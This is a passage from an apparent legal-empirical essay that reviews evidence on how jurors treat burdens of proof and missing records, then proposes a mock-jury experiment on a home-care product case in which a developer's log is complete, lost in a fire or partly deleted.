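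Changes to the table could provide a better test. GAO's earlier report, *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, records complaints that recent changes had made compensation too hard to obtain. When the government removes an injury from the table, researchers could compare similar claims filed shortly before and after. They would have to allow for a rush of claims before the deadline, and for new medical evidence that may have both prompted the change and weakened the later claims.

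These schemes are useful evidence on delay, abandoned claims and disputes over basic facts, but a poor guide to how a jury would treat a home-care presumption. Unlike jurors, the people deciding these claims apply the same legal test repeatedly.

### Do jurors care more about the missing log?

Jurors might pay little attention to the formal burden and still react strongly to a company that has lost or hidden its records. Many judges expect them to. The Texas Supreme Court warned in 2014 that instructions about lost evidence can produce verdicts based on the parties' behaviour in the lawsuit rather than the facts. In *The Adverse Inference Instruction After Revised Rule 37(e)* (2014), Scheindlin, then a federal judge, and Orr consider such fears somewhat overblown. They argue that jurors routinely assess people's intentions and can use common sense to judge what a lost document probably contained.

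In one lawsuit, the owners of a burned barn told their insurer that they had no photographs of its upper floor, but a witness remembered seeing one. The judge let the jurors decide whether the photograph existed and whether the owners had a good explanation for not producing it. If the jurors found the explanation unsatisfactory, they could draw a permissive inference that the photograph would have hurt the owners' case.

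Experiments with police body cameras show that the form of a record can influence jurors. According to UIC Today's *Jurors respond negatively to police overreactions to Black Americans*, mock jurors who watched footage of an arrest found the officer less credible than did those who read a transcript or did not know that footage existed. But that experiment did not test how jurors react when they know a record is missing, and a single verdict such as *Benavides* cannot settle the question.

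### A proposed experiment

A researcher could test both explanations by giving mock jurors the home-care case with one of the two model instructions and one of three logs. The predictions below show how the results would differ.

| Log | If the formal burden drives verdicts | If suspicion drives verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete but inconclusive | The patient wins more often under burden-shifting | The instruction makes little difference |
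| Incomplete because of a fire at an outside data centre | The same gap between instructions | The instruction makes little difference |
| Incomplete because the developer deleted part of it after the patient complained | The same gap between instructions | The patient wins much more often under both instructions |

The results might fall between these two columns. For example, the burden of proof might matter only when part of the log is missing, because jurors feel able to decide when the record is complete.

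The complete log should not reveal who was at fault, because the experiment would then mostly measure the effect of knowing the answer. The researcher should first test the complete log and the fire version on people outside the experiment, without an instruction on the burden of proof, and adjust both until the average estimated probability of a defect is close to 50 percent for each. The deletion version should then contain the same surviving entries as the fire version, so that only the reason for the gap differs.

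Participants should give a verdict on whether a defect caused the injury and estimate the probability that it did. Half should give the probability first, to check whether people adjust it to fit their verdict. At the end, everyone should be asked which side wins if the jury cannot decide. If most people get that wrong, a small difference in results between the instructions might mean only that the wording failed to convey the rule.

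The researcher would need about 800 people in each of the six groups, or 4,800 in total. If deletion changed the effect of the burden by ten percentage points, a study of that size would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. It would be almost ten times as large as Schwartz and Seaman's main experiment, but feasible online.

A smaller second stage should have participants discuss the case in juries of six or twelve. A juror who understands the burden of proof might correct the others, or one who is angry about the deletion might persuade them to ignore the burden.
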